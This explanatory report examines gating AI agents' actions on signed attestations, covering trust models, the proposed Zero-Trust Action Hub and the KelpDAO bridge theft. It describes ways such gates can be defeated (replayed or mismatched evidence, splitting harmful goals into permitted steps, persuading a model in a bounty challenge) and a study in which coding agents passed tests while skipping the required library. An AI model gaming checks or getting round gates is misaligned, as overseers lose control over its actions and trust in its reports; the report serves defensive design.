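# Where trust goes when an AI agent's actions are gated on external attestations

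## What it means to gate an agent's actions on attestations

Gating an artificial intelligence (AI) agent's actions on attestations means preventing the agent from taking certain actions until outside parties have signed statements that certain facts are true. For example, a company's agent that handles supplier invoices might be able to pay for a shipment only after the warehouse has signed a statement that the goods arrived.

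*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an AI agent as a language model inside software that runs a loop of planning, acting with the available tools and observing the outcome. In the invoice example, the agent reads the invoice, matches it to a purchase order and requests payment, but the gate holds the bank credentials. An attestation is a signed statement that some fact holds, made by a party other than the agent. That party is the attester, in this case the warehouse. A gate is a mechanism, usually an ordinary program, that lets an action through only if the required attestations are present and meet the policy. The policy here is a fixed rule to pay if the warehouse attests that it received the quantity on the invoice. Payment is a governed action, meaning one the agent cannot carry out without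 passing the gate. The administrator, somebody in the finance department, can rewrite the policy or add a name to the list of accepted attesters. This role is easy to overlook because it leaves no trace in a normal payment.

Agents that spend money are already in commercial use. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026. Cardholders at two banks can authorise an agent to complete a purchase, and the merchant and the banks on both sides can see that an agent made it. Recognising the agent shows who is buying, but somebody must separately attest to whether the goods arrived.

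### Who is trusted, and for what

In security engineering, whether a component is trusted depends on its position in the system. Ross Anderson's *What Is Security Engineering?* adopts the US National Security Agency (NSA) definition, in which a trusted component is "one whose failure can break the security policy" and a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. In Anderson's example, an NSA employee who sells key material to a foreign diplomat is trusted but not trustworthy. When an agent's actions are gated, a party is trusted if its error or dishonesty can make the wrong action happen, whether or not anyone has confidence in it.

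Without a gate, an agent that misreads an invoice can send money for goods that never came. The gate stops the agent from doing this alone, but a clerk who miscounts pallets can now cause the same wrong payment, as can a thief who copies the warehouse's signing key, an administrator who registers a fake warehouse, or a programmer who leaves a flaw in the gate. The company also still relies on the agent to choose which invoices to submit, and the agent may never submit one that the company owes. Buterin (2015), a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, makes the general point in *Visions, Part 2* that trust depends on what one relies on a person to do or not to do, and is neither a yes-or-no matter nor a single quantity.

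The same essay discusses the word "trustless", which blockchain promoters often apply to their systems. Buterin writes, "'Trustlessness' in its absolute form does not exist." For any system that people maintain, some combination of motives would lead them to collude against its users. A designer who calls a system trustless is claiming that it keeps working under a wider range of motives. Under the definition above, that is a claim about who can break a guarantee and how many of them would have to act together.

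Suppose a payment needs signatures from five of eight people, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of being corrupt. The chance that at least five are corrupt is about 1 in 65,000, compared with 1 in 20 for a single signer. This figure holds only if the signers are independent. If all eight read the same faulty inventory database, one error misleads them all, and the extra signatures add almost no protection. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event makes several supposedly independent attesters wrong together. The trustless ideal still has appeal. In November 2025, Buterin and two co-authors published a "Trustless Manifesto". It urged developers to rely on mathematics and consensus instead of people or platforms, according to Blockworks' *Ethereum’s ‘Trustless Manifesto’ and the return to first principles*.

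### A genuine signature, a true statement, a right action

A digital signature uses a pair of matching keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Signing software combines the private key with the text of a message to produce a string of digits, and anyone with the public key can check that the string fits the text. Changing one character of the message makes the check fail, and nobody can feasibly produce a string that passes without the private key.

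A successful check therefore establishes that someone with access to the private key signed this exact text. It does not establish who signed it or what state their computer was in. Sokolov (2026) points out in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* that an operator could swap the audited model for another, and the log of the agent's actions would still be well formed and correctly signed. A signature alone also does not show whether the statement is current. Anderson gives the example of a seven-month-old cheque in a country where cheques lapse after six months, which is invalid even though nobody has altered it. A gate that did not check for this could pay twice on one delivery receipt, so designers put an order number and an expiry time inside the signed text.

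A valid signature does not show that the signed statement is true. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2024), the leading web standard for signed credentials, defines "verification" as checking that a credential is an authentic and current statement of its issuer, and states that this "does not imply evaluation of the truth of claims". In a separate step, "validation", the recipient decides whether a claim from that issuer is good enough for the purpose at hand. Recipients trust certain issuers for certain claims. A company might accept the warehouse's word that pumps arrived but not its word on the supplier's bank details. The data model had become a full web standard by May 2025, according to W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.0*, so the distinction is settled practice among the people who build these systems.

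Even a true statement can lead to a wrong payment. Because the policy requires only that the pumps have arrived, the gate would allow payment even if they arrived broken, the company paid for them last week, or a dishonest employee ordered them for a friend's firm. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) proposes a gate of this kind, the Zero-Trust Action Hub, in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, but concedes that enforcing a policy faithfully does not ensure that the policy is correct or that the agent's request matches what its human principal wanted.

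These problems need different repairs. Storing keys more securely won't prevent a clerk from miscounting, and if the policy doesn't check whether an invoice is a duplicate, even a perfect count won't fix that.

### The oracle problem

If a program's next step depends on a fact about the outside world, such as what a warehouse contains, a person or device has to report that fact, and the program cannot independently check the report. In the blockchain literature, this is called the oracle problem. An oracle is an attester, or a system of attesters, that reports outside facts to a program. *Blockchain Oracle Design Patterns* (2021) frames the problem as how to move real-world data into and out of a blockchain, and describes oracles as trusted third-party services.

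*Farewell to Westphalia* (2025), a book on blockchains and government, uses an example similar to the warehouse: a program that promises delivery of orange juice concentrate. At some point someone must reliably record information about physical oranges in the digital ledger. The book compares oracles to sense organs, and the difficulty to the old philosophical problem of how anybody knows anything about the external world. Financial programs also depend on outside information. *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (2025) notes that a flawless program can swap two digital currencies on its own, but needs an oracle to supply the exchange rate. The same paper points out that bugs and poor programming can produce bad data even when everyone acts in good faith.

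According to *Formalizing Oracle Trust Models for blockchain-based business applications* (2022), the computers that run a blockchain check one another's work before they accept a new entry, but an oracle's report goes in without that collective check. The paper concludes that an application can fail even when its oracle is honest and well programmed, because the data may have been wrong or tampered with at the source. Replacing the warehouse clerk with a sensor does not remove this risk. A scale can report that a pallet weighs 900 kilograms, but it would give the same reading for 900 kilograms of bricks, and its accuracy depends on whoever installed and calibrated it.

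### Blockchains, stake and false identities

Much of the evidence on how such gates fail comes from blockchains. Buterin describes a blockchain as a database that anyone can read, in which each user can write only to their own portion, and which runs programs with guaranteed execution. Many computers keep copies and agree on new entries by a shared procedure, so no single operator can secretly alter the record. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that moves assets automatically when its conditions are met. Such a contract could hold the supplier's money and pay it out when the warehouse's signed report arrives, without an accountant.

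Because a smart contract cannot check whether an attestation is true, designers often try to make lying expensive. The attester deposits money, called its stake, and loses it if its statement turns out to be false or, in systems that settle disputes by vote, if it ends up on the losing side. This penalty is called slashing. If the warehouse deposits $50,000, a supplier who wants a false receipt must offer it at least that much when exposure is certain, but only about $25,000 when the chance of exposure is one half and the warehouse cares only about the average outcome. The cost of corruption is the amount an attacker must spend to get a false attestation accepted, and a receipt worth $80,000 to the supplier exceeds it in both cases. Slashing also requires somebody to establish that the statement was false, which is another fact the contract cannot check. Anyone relying on the attestation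 therefore also trusts the final reviewer, the party whose decision on that question cannot be appealed within the system.

Asking several attesters instead of one helps only if different parties control them. Opening an account on a public network usually costs little, so one party can run dozens of accounts that pass as separate people or agents. These accounts are called Sybil identities, and Reid and colleagues trace the attack to a 2002 paper by John Douceur. If a policy accepts any three of five attesters and one firm secretly runs three, that firm can satisfy the policy alone. Designers can respond by counting staked money instead of accounts, which makes extra accounts pointless but gives the most influence to whoever has the most money.

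Blockchain finance supplies much of the evidence for two reasons. Its gates act without human review, so a false attestation causes a loss within minutes or seconds, before anyone can question it. The losses are also public because anyone can read the ledger, whereas a company that pays on a forged delivery receipt has good reason to keep quiet. The thefts from KelpDAO, Mango Markets and Drift are among the best documented cases of an automated gate acting on false or manipulated information. None of these thefts required an AI agent, but a gate runs the same checks whoever sends the request, so an agent could exploit the same weaknesses as a human thief. The size of the losses is less representative of other settings, because a company can often recall a bank transfer or sue its warehouse, while a blockchain transfer is usually final.

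### Two positions on what a gate achieves

One view is that gating replaces trust in an opaque agent with evidence that others can check. Salfeld-Nebgen argues from the example of older institutions. A prescription for a controlled drug, for instance, needs a verified patient record, a clearance for drug interactions and a valid registration, each from a separate authority, but nobody monitors the physician's reasoning before it goes through. In the opinion piece *Technology Innovation Institute* (2026), Aaraj, who heads the research institute of that name, imagines a finance agent that routes supplier payments and asks what would show that it stayed within its limits. Aaraj argues that a written policy is only a claim about expected behaviour, and that companies need a way to confirm actual behaviour. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) puts the security checks outside the agent's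 language model, so that access depends on deterministic verification and not on the model's behaviour.

The case is strongest when the fact in question is mathematical. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents wrote programs that check the answers of solvers, which are tools that search for solutions to logic problems. The agents had to supply machine-checked proofs that these checkers were correct, so no human needed to review the code. One checker ran as fast as the fastest unverified equivalent. The oracle problem doesn't arise here, because the computer can examine all the evidence itself. The paper still lists several things that remain trusted: kernels, compilers, a few parsers and the specifications, which state what the software is supposed to do. If a specification is wrong, even a valid proof doesn't show that the software does what was intended.

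The opposing position is that gating only moves the trust, and some of its best support comes from people who design these systems. Sokolov proposes using a chip to attest to the software an agent runs on, but writes that trust then shifts to the chip's vendor and to whoever appraises the chip's reports, so hardware attestation "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it". *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes a similar shift with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a fact about its AI system without revealing the underlying data. Trust moves to the cryptography and to the link between the proof and the actual system. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) assumes that every agent may be malicious, but its design still requires trust in the software that observes and signs the agents' output, its signing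 key, the registry that admits operators and the program that verifies the records. Reid and colleagues add that agents may attack or capture the infrastructure meant to verify them.

The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. Hardly anyone who has built a gate maintains that it eliminates trust. They dispute whether the parties who now hold that trust are easier to check and harder to corrupt than the agent was. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, addresses the objection for attesters who certify how well an agent performs. Mittal proposes that an attester publish a test others can rerun, so that it acts more like a notary than a judge. Callers who distrust every attester can test the agent themselves. Attesters can also post bonds, which they forfeit if a rerun shows that they inflated the result. Mittal grants that collusion may still be profitable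 in the short run, and that where nobody can cheaply reproduce the result, "the trust problem genuinely returns".

The warehouse is closer to that last case than to a benchmark. An auditor can repeat a software test next month and expect much the same result, but Tuesday's delivery happened only once, and after the pumps have gone to customers, the auditor can't count them in the warehouse.

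## The Zero-Trust Action Hub: an agent that must collect signed evidence

The Zero-Trust Action Hub is a proposed gate for AI agents that take actions with serious consequences, such as deploying software or prescribing drugs. Salfeld-Nebgen described it in June 2026 and has published a proof-of-concept program, but reports no measured results. The agent can plan and reason freely, but it must collect the evidence for each governed action itself.

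Controls that monitor an agent's tool calls can block a forbidden tool or limit how often the agent uses a permitted one. But a request to deploy a program looks the same to these controls whether the program passed or failed its tests, because the test result is in another system. Salfeld-Nebgen's design addresses this by having that system sign a statement of the result, which the agent then delivers.

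### From request to decision

Salfeld-Nebgen calls the agent a courier, since it carries evidence that it cannot write itself. Suppose the agent has finished a new feature and wants to deploy it to production, meaning the servers that customers use. The process has four steps:

1. The agent declares its intent to deploy. The hub replies with a random string, called the intent identifier, and a list of the attestations it requires.
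2. The agent takes the identifier to each attester. Each attester checks one condition and signs a message containing its own name, the identifier, an expiry time and its findings.
3. The agent submits the signed messages. The hub checks them and applies a fixed policy, which denies the request unless every condition holds.
4. If the policy permits the action, the hub either carries it out or gives the agent a signed token that covers only that action. It also records the decision and the evidence in a log. Each entry depends mathematically on the earlier ones, so anyone who checks the log can detect a later alteration.

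The agent reads the requirements for each governed action from a published file, so an organisation can add an attester without changing the agent. The policy always gives the same decision for the same facts, which lets an auditor rerun a decision from the log. A rerun can show that the hub misapplied the policy, but not that an attester was wrong.

### Deploying software to production

In the deployment example, the hub needs three attestations. One comes from the continuous integration (CI) system, which builds the software and runs its tests. The code-review system attests to the number of approvals and unresolved comments, and a security scanner attests to the number of known vulnerabilities at each severity level. Before applying the policy, the hub runs a series of checks, each blocking a different kind of failure.

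The hub accepts only signatures that match a public key registered in advance, so without the CI system's private key, the agent cannot forge a "tests passed" message or raise the coverage figure in a genuine one.

Intent binding prevents replay, the reuse of old evidence for a new request. If the agent submits last week's clean security scan, the hub finds last week's identifier in it and rejects the request. The agent cannot swap in the new identifier because the scanner signed the old one as part of the message. Since the identifiers are random, the agent also cannot guess a future one and collect favourable attestations ahead of time.

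The freshness check rejects any attestation that arrives after its expiry time, even if it carries the right identifier. Without this check, an agent could collect a clean scan, wait three hours and submit it after researchers have disclosed a new vulnerability. The completeness check stops an agent from hiding a bad security scan by leaving it out, because the hub rejects a request with a missing scan as it would one with a forged scan.

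The hub then combines the verified facts and applies the policy. The tests must pass and cover at least 80 percent of the code. The change needs at least two approvals and no unresolved comments, and the scanner must have found no critical or high-severity vulnerabilities. In Salfeld-Nebgen's sample message, the CI system reports 94.2 percent coverage, which passes. A figure of 79.9 percent would fail regardless of what the agent argued.

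The intent identifier does not tie the attestations to a single version of the code. The sample CI message contains the identifier and the test results, but not the build or code version tested. Suppose version A passes its tests at 12:00 but has a serious vulnerability. At 12:02 the agent fixes the vulnerability but breaks a test, producing version B, which gets a clean scan at 12:03. Both attestations are genuine, unexpired and bound to the same intent, yet neither version passed both checks. To prevent this, the hub would have to record the version when the agent declares its intent, and every attester would have to examine that version.

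Das (2026), in *Attestation-Bound Execution Finality for AI Accelerators and Confidential Workloads*, proposes a tighter binding. This draft for an internet standards body ties each authorisation to a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the exact request. Changing a payment from $100 to $100,000 changes the fingerprint, so the authorisation no longer works. Das warns that an attacker can substitute any detail the fingerprint leaves out. For a deployment, each attester could sign the fingerprint of the build it examined. Like Salfeld-Nebgen, Das reports no measured results.

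Salfeld-Nebgen's published checks also do not test whether the agent has already used an intent, so the agent could submit the same evidence twice before it expires. A second deployment of the same build may do no harm, but a second prescription or payment could. Other designs make each authorisation valid for only one use. Wu, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested this rule in *From Intent to Execution Grant* with 32 simultaneous requests to use one authorisation. Exactly one request succeeded in each of 100 trials.

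### What a passed test is worth

Even a true attestation about the right build may be weak evidence that the software works. Coverage measures how much of the code the tests run, so a test can raise coverage without checking whether the result is correct. The agent asking to deploy may also have written the tests, in which case the CI system can correctly attest that they passed, but the agent decided what they checked.

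Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, measured the difference that an independent tester makes. An AI agent wrote three small services and tests for them. The same model, in a new session without the first agent's conversation or tests, then wrote a second set of tests. The builder's tests caught 85.1 percent of 46 deliberately planted faults on average, and the independent tests caught 95.4 percent. A verifier from another company did no better than the builder, although the study compared only one pair of models.

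The agent's original programs were all correct, so the experiment measured how well the tests would detect a fault, not how often agents ship faulty programs. Even after the researchers corrected an error in their testing software, a gate relying on the independent tests would have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs.

An organisation could require tests from an independent party, but it would then have to trust that party as well. The two approvals also require trust. If one person controls both reviewers' accounts, the code-review system can accurately report two approvals when only one person has looked at the code.

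### Prescribing a controlled drug

Salfeld-Nebgen's second example applies the hub to an AI clinical agent that prescribes controlled drugs. Separate attesters cover patient records, drug interactions and US Drug Enforcement Administration licences. The policy requires a patient aged at least 18, a cleared interaction check and a valid licence. For a controlled drug, the prescriber must also have authority to prescribe drugs in that legal class.

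The drug-interaction checker also reports whether a drug is controlled. If it wrongly reports that a drug is not controlled, the hub skips the check on the prescriber's authority to prescribe that class of drug. One false attestation can therefore turn off a check that depends on a different attester, even if that attester is accurate.

The example also shows how one governed action can depend on another. If the patient has transferred from another provider, the policy requires a signed receipt showing that the release of the patient's medical records went through the hub. If a precondition involves a calculation, such as a dose, the agent can run approved code itself and submit proof of which code ran.

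### Facts that change after the check

The hub acts on a fact some time after an attester has checked it. Security engineers call this the time-of-check to time-of-use gap. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes how an AI agent reads something, such as a calendar, and then acts as though it hasn't changed since. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that has a message waiting to go out when the recipient's contact details change or someone withdraws approval.

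Suppose the licence attester confirms at 12:00 that a doctor's licence is valid, and the attestation expires at 12:05. The authorities suspend the licence at 12:02, and the agent submits its evidence at 12:04. The signature is genuine, the identifier matches and the attestation has not expired, so the hub allows a prescription under a suspended licence. Without an expiry time, the agent could have used the same attestation weeks later. Expiry limits how old the evidence can be, but does not guarantee that it is still true.

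How much this matters depends on how often the fact changes. To illustrate with invented rates, a fact that changes at random about once a month has roughly a 1 in 8,640 chance of changing in any given five minutes. If it changes about once an hour, the chance is roughly 8 percent. These figures would understate the risk from an agent that can choose its timing, because an agent that expects the suspension at 12:02 can request the attestation at 12:00.

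Shorter expiry times reduce the risk but make the gate harder to use. If one attester takes six minutes to respond and the others' attestations last five, the agent may have to collect the others again. Salfeld-Nebgen's rule covers when the agent presents an attestation, but if the hub issues a token instead of acting itself, the agent may use the token some time after the hub has made its decision. The token therefore needs its own short expiry time.

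The gap would close if the system could check a fact and act on it in one uninterruptible step. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) identifies the lack of such a step as the root cause of the problem in browser agents. A web page can change in the seconds a model spends deciding what to click. The paper proposes checking for relevant changes immediately before the action, which reduces the exposure. Salfeld-Nebgen likewise suggests a last-minute revocation check or a new attestation for facts that can change abruptly.

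### Related designs with measurements

He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, built a broker that checks requests from agents managing cloud servers just before carrying them out. It compares each request with the exact parameters approved earlier, makes sure that nobody has used the approval before, and queries the live system. On Amazon's cloud service, the live query added about 85 milliseconds, a small delay for an occasional high-risk change. The broker blocked every request in 1,000 trials of each of nine faults it was designed to catch, including replayed approvals and altered parameters. Revoking an approval took up to 5.2 seconds to have an effect, and the cloud service's report of its own state can be out of date, so there is still a small risk that the broker will allow a change it should block.

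*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) offers evidence that a gate can hold after an attacker has persuaded the agent. The Open Agent Passport checks each tool call against fixed rules, such as a spending limit, in a median of 53 milliseconds. In a public challenge with a $5,000 bounty, attackers persuaded the model to misbehave 74.6 percent of the time under a permissive policy. Under a restrictive policy, a comparable group failed in all 879 attempts. The result supports putting the decision outside the model, but it does not show how much legitimate work the restrictive policy would also have blocked. The rules also applied to the agent's requests, not to outside facts like those the Hub's attesters report.

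Salfeld-Nebgen has no comparable figures, so it is unclear how long an agent would take to collect its attestations or how often the Hub would refuse a legitimate request. Salfeld-Nebgen expects the overhead to be worthwhile for high-stakes actions but perhaps not for routine ones.

### Who is trusted once the hub is in place

The hub removes the agent's ability to deploy software on its own authority. Several other parties can now cause a wrong deployment through error or dishonesty:

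| Trusted party | How its failure could lead to a wrong deployment |
|---|---|
| Each attester | The scanner misses a vulnerability, or its operator reports a scan that never ran |
| Whoever guards an attester's private key | A thief copies the CI system's key and signs "tests passed" |
| The hub and its operators | A bug skips a check, or an intruder uses the hub's own power to deploy |
| The policy writer | The policy sets the coverage threshold too low or omits an important check |
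| Whoever chooses the governed actions | The list includes deployment but leaves out a settings change with the same effect |
| The administrator | Someone registers a fake scanner's public key as genuine |

Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges most of this. The limitations section calls attesters' honesty "a foundational assumption" and states that a leaked signing key undermines the guarantee for the condition it covers. Salfeld-Nebgen also leaves the choice of policy and the list of governed actions to the organisation's judgement. The theft from KelpDAO shows what can happen when a false attestation is accepted, and the theft from Drift shows why control over the list of attesters matters.

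An attacker may have to corrupt only one of the three attesters. Salfeld-Nebgen correctly writes that no single party supplies the full basis for a decision, but each attester in the examples is the only source for its own condition. If a build has passed its tests and has two approvals but contains a critical vulnerability, one false statement from the scanner is enough to get it deployed. Adding a second independent scanner would make this attack harder only if the policy required both scanners to report a clean result.

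If the hub holds the credentials for production, an intruder who controls it could deploy software without collecting any evidence. The intruder could not use the hub to forge the attesters' signatures, so the log would help an auditor discover later that the hub had acted without valid evidence. That is of little use if the action was irreversible.

The list of governed actions may be the hardest part to get right. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. An organisation would use only a small fraction of these, but it must still work out which combinations could produce an effect it wants to control. The gate also has to be the only route to that effect. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a similar gateway,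 acknowledges that a compromised agent with its own built-in tools could act without consulting the gateway. Likewise, installing the Hub achieves very little if the agent can still read a production password.

### What the agent still decides

The agent still chooses which action to request, when and why. It could deploy a well-tested feature that nobody asked for, or prescribe a permitted drug when another would suit the patient better. Salfeld-Nebgen concedes this gap and compares the agent to a physician who follows every procedure while writing a prescription for an illegitimate purpose.

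*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) explains why this gap is difficult to close. Whether an action follows the rules has a yes-or-no answer. Whether it does what the user wanted can only be estimated, because intent has no formal definition and nobody can observe it directly, even afterwards. Bhatia and Neuman therefore object to the name of Verifiable Intent, a payments standard from Mastercard and Google, although they consider its cryptography sound. The Hub's "intent identifier" could cause the same confusion, because it identifies a request but contains no information about whether the request serves its owner's purpose.

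An agent can also divide a harmful goal into steps that are each permitted. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives a deployment example. An agent diagnosing a fault is allowed to select an unreviewed build and to direct customer traffic to the build it selects. If it does both without recording a review in between, customers receive unreviewed code. A gate that checks only the second request must give the same answer whether or not the review took place.

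Transfer limits have a similar problem. One of Uchibeke's sample policies limits an agent to $5,000 per transfer and $25,000 per day. The agent could still send $25,000 in five permitted transfers, and do the same the next day. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on agent authorisation and identify limiting the combined effect of permitted actions as one of the field's two main unsolved problems.

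The Hub's signed receipts solve part of this problem. A policy can require a receipt showing that a review took place before it lets an agent direct traffic to a build. A rule that forbids an action because of something the agent did earlier is harder to enforce, since the agent has no reason to submit a receipt that counts against it. The Hub would have to consult its own records, but Salfeld-Nebgen describes the log as a tool for auditors, not as an input to the policy.

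Zhu and Wang's own design does keep track of earlier steps. It prevented the forbidden result in all 48 test cases where an agent drifted towards one, and it allowed all 48 harmless counterparts to finish. However, it depends on a structured task description that a person or a trusted service has approved in advance, so somebody still has to anticipate which combinations of steps are dangerous.

Refusing an action partway through a task can do harm too. Bhatia and Neuman imagine an agent that pays a holding deposit on a rental flat. The letting agency's agent then demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor correctly stops the exchange, and the user loses the flat and the deposit. A human might have negotiated or decided that the flat was worth the loss of privacy. A gate that checks the payment and the disclosure separately can approve the payment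 without accounting for what happens if it later refuses the disclosure.

### How much better attesters would help

A harmful action can pass the gate in two ways. Either all its preconditions are true and it is harmful anyway, or at least one precondition is false and a false attestation hides this. Better attesters can reduce only the second kind of failure.

Suppose there are H harmful requests. A share m of them meet every precondition, and a share f of the rest get through because of false attestations. The number that pass is H × [m + (1 − m) × f].

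In an invented example, 90 of 100 harmful requests fail at least one precondition and 10 meet them all. If false attestations let through 2 percent of the 90, an average of 1.8 of those pass along with the 10, for a total of 11.8. The gate stops the other 88.2, which an agent with its own credentials could have carried out. That is a large benefit, but perfect attesters would stop only another 1.8.

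The 2 percent figure assumes that false attestations are occasional errors. A stolen key could let many more requests through. Suppose 30 of the 90 requests fail only the security scan, and a thief who controls the agent also obtains the scanner's key. All 30 would then pass, along with the original 10 and 2 percent of the other 60, for a total of 41.2. An organisation worried about theft may therefore benefit more from protecting each attester's key than from reducing the attester's ordinary error rate.

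The share of harmful requests that meet every precondition is not fixed either. The agent learns from the Hub what evidence it needs, so an agent trying to pass will shift its requests towards those that qualify. If 50 of the 100 harmful requests met every precondition instead of 10, all 50 would pass, along with one of the other 50 at the same 2 percent rate. Perfect attesters would stop only that one of the 51.

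Agents can drift towards what a gate checks even when they are not trying to defeat it. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, asked two commercial coding agents to rebuild a data table as a reusable software library. In 12 runs, the agents had access to a suite of 222 tests but could not read the tests' code. In seven of those runs, the agents scored 221 or 222, but at least one of the four library components the researchers inspected was missing or unused. The agents had put the tested behaviour in a demonstration program instead. In six runs without access to the tests, the agents used the library for all four components but scored only 148 to 189.

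The study is small, and the researchers do not accuse the agents of cheating. But a gate that required every test to pass would have admitted four of the seven defective libraries, each with a true "tests passed" attestation, and refused all six genuine but unfinished ones.

Changing the policy can block harmful requests that better attesters would still let through. In the original example, a new precondition that excluded five of the 10 qualifying requests would reduce the total from 11.8 to 6.9, assuming the same 2 percent error rate. That is a larger reduction than perfect attesters would achieve. Salfeld-Nebgen also recommends human review of novel or unusual request patterns, which could catch some harmful requests that no written precondition anticipates. But the reviewer then has to judge the agent's purpose, which the Hub was designed to avoid.

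## The KelpDAO bridge theft: a valid signature on a false statement

On 18 April 2026, attackers took 116,500 rsETH tokens, worth about $292 million, from a smart contract belonging to the blockchain finance project KelpDAO. The contract's policy required only a correctly signed attestation, and it released the tokens because it had received one for a message that nobody had sent. Salfeld-Nebgen's Hub assumes that its attesters are sound, but KelpDAO's attester signed a false statement even though its signing keys were safe and nobody has accused it of dishonesty.

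The rsETH token represents ether (Ethereum's currency) that people have deposited with KelpDAO to earn a return. Holders can trade the token or borrow against it while the ether remains deposited.

### What the bridge gated

A blockchain cannot read another blockchain's records, so moving a token between them requires a bridge. The owner locks the token in a contract on the first chain, and the bridge creates a substitute on the second. To go back, the owner destroys the substitute and the contract releases the original. A bridge should create or release assets on one chain only when a matching, genuine action has happened on the other (Samiha, Rahman and Mukta, 2026, *Attack Patterns in Cross-chain Bridges*). The release is the governed action, and it faces the oracle problem, which is that the contract must trust someone to report what happened on the other chain (Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski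 and Bouzerand, 2026, *Lessons Not Learned*).

KelpDAO built its bridge on software from LayerZero, a company that carries messages between blockchains. Each application that uses the software decides how many attesters must sign a message, and which ones. LayerZero calls an attester a "decentralized verifier network", but the one KelpDAO relied on was a group of signing servers that LayerZero alone operated. KelpDAO's policy required only that attester's signature for messages from Unichain, another blockchain. The contract held $1.07 billion in reserves at the time, according to Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026).

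According to the forged message, someone had given up 116,500 rsETH on Unichain. The message named the right counterpart contract there, and the registered attester had signed it, so it passed every check. The security firm OpenZeppelin concluded that all the contracts involved had worked as designed. Auditors had reviewed the underlying code repeatedly, but the number of required attesters was a setting, which code reviews do not normally cover.

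### From the contract to a developer's computer

LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026) traces the false attestation to one developer, whose computer the attackers had taken over. KelpDAO's contract depended on the attester's signature, the attester depended on servers that answer queries about a blockchain's records, and those servers depended on the developer's team, which maintained them.

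On 6 March, the attackers tricked the developer into downloading malicious software that captured session keys, the temporary credentials that keep a user logged in. The keys let them get past LayerZero's two-step login. From 30 March they explored the company's cloud systems, and between 16 and 18 April they altered the program running on two of the data servers. At 16:30 UTC on 18 April, they flooded the attester's outside data providers with traffic until the providers stopped responding. The attester's software switched to the two altered servers, the only sources it could still reach. The contract released the tokens 65 minutes later. CrowdStrike and Mandiant, the security companies LayerZero hired to investigate, attributed the attack to North Korea.

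The attackers did not need the signing keys, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had copied them. Keeping the keys in more secure hardware would have made no difference. Waiting longer for the source blockchain to confirm the transaction would not have helped either, because the attester got its confirmation data from the same altered servers.

LayerZero's monitoring missed the attack because the altered servers returned false data only to the attester and answered the monitoring tools' queries correctly. A monitor can catch this kind of tampering only by comparing the data the attester received with data from another source. LayerZero says it is now developing such a comparison.

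The switch to the altered servers was a safety feature. LayerZero had combined its own servers with outside providers so that the attester could keep working if some of them failed. If the attester had stopped signing when the outside providers went down, the theft would have failed. But then anyone who could flood those providers with traffic could have halted every transfer that needed the attester's signature.

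An AI agent's gate can have the same weakness. In the Hub's deployment example, the CI system signs a test result that comes from whichever machine ran the tests. Someone who can alter results on that machine can get a valid "tests passed" signature without touching the CI system's key. A coding agent may start with more access to that machine than the KelpDAO thieves had to LayerZero's servers, because it often works inside the same company's systems with a developer's credentials. The loss is less likely to be final than in the KelpDAO theft, since a company can usually withdraw a bad deployment.

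### What the attack cost, and who paid

LayerZero's report does not estimate what the attack cost, so the cost of corruption is unknown. The attackers needed one deceived developer, about six weeks, custom software and enough traffic to overwhelm the outside providers. That took skill, but it is hard to imagine it cost close to $292 million. Runtime Verification argues that AI tools are making the preparation cheaper by helping attackers map what a system depends on, but it offers no measurements and sells a service that does this mapping for defenders.

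KelpDAO noticed the theft and paused its contracts within the hour. yyctrader's *Kelp DAO Accuses LayerZero of Deflecting Blame for $300M Bridge Hack* describes a rebuttal in which KelpDAO says the pause blocked two more forged messages, together worth over $100 million, that the attester had already signed. LayerZero reports that the attack compromised no other transactions. Both accounts can be true if LayerZero counted only messages that released tokens.

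Much of the loss fell on people who had no say in KelpDAO's choice of attester. The thieves deposited 89,567 rsETH tokens at Aave, a lending service, and borrowed about $190 million in ether against them. Aave's contracts also worked as written, accepting real rsETH tokens as collateral even though the ether meant to back them was missing. Aave faced an estimated $124 million to $230 million in loans that nobody would repay, according to The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* (2026). An industry recovery fund had raised more than $300 million by early May.

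### The dispute over the single attester

LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), published the day after the theft, blamed KelpDAO. It said that LayerZero had consistently recommended using several attesters, that KelpDAO had chosen one anyway, and that the protocol had "functioned exactly as intended". KelpDAO replied on 20 April that the single attester was LayerZero's documented default. Unchained reported that the two teams had shared a communications channel since January 2024, and that KelpDAO said it had never received a specific recommendation there to change the setting.

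On 5 May KelpDAO said that LayerZero staff had approved the setup. Its memo described eight discussions over about two and a half years in which LayerZero raised no objection, and included a screenshot of a LayerZero employee apparently writing, "No problem on using defaults either". CoinDesk (2026) could not authenticate the exchange. KelpDAO's other evidence is easier to check because it comes from public blockchain records. About 47 percent of the 2,665 active contracts on LayerZero required only one attester at the time, and another 45 percent required two. If those figures are right, around 1,250 contracts had the same weakness as KelpDAO's, although their single attester was not necessarily LayerZero.

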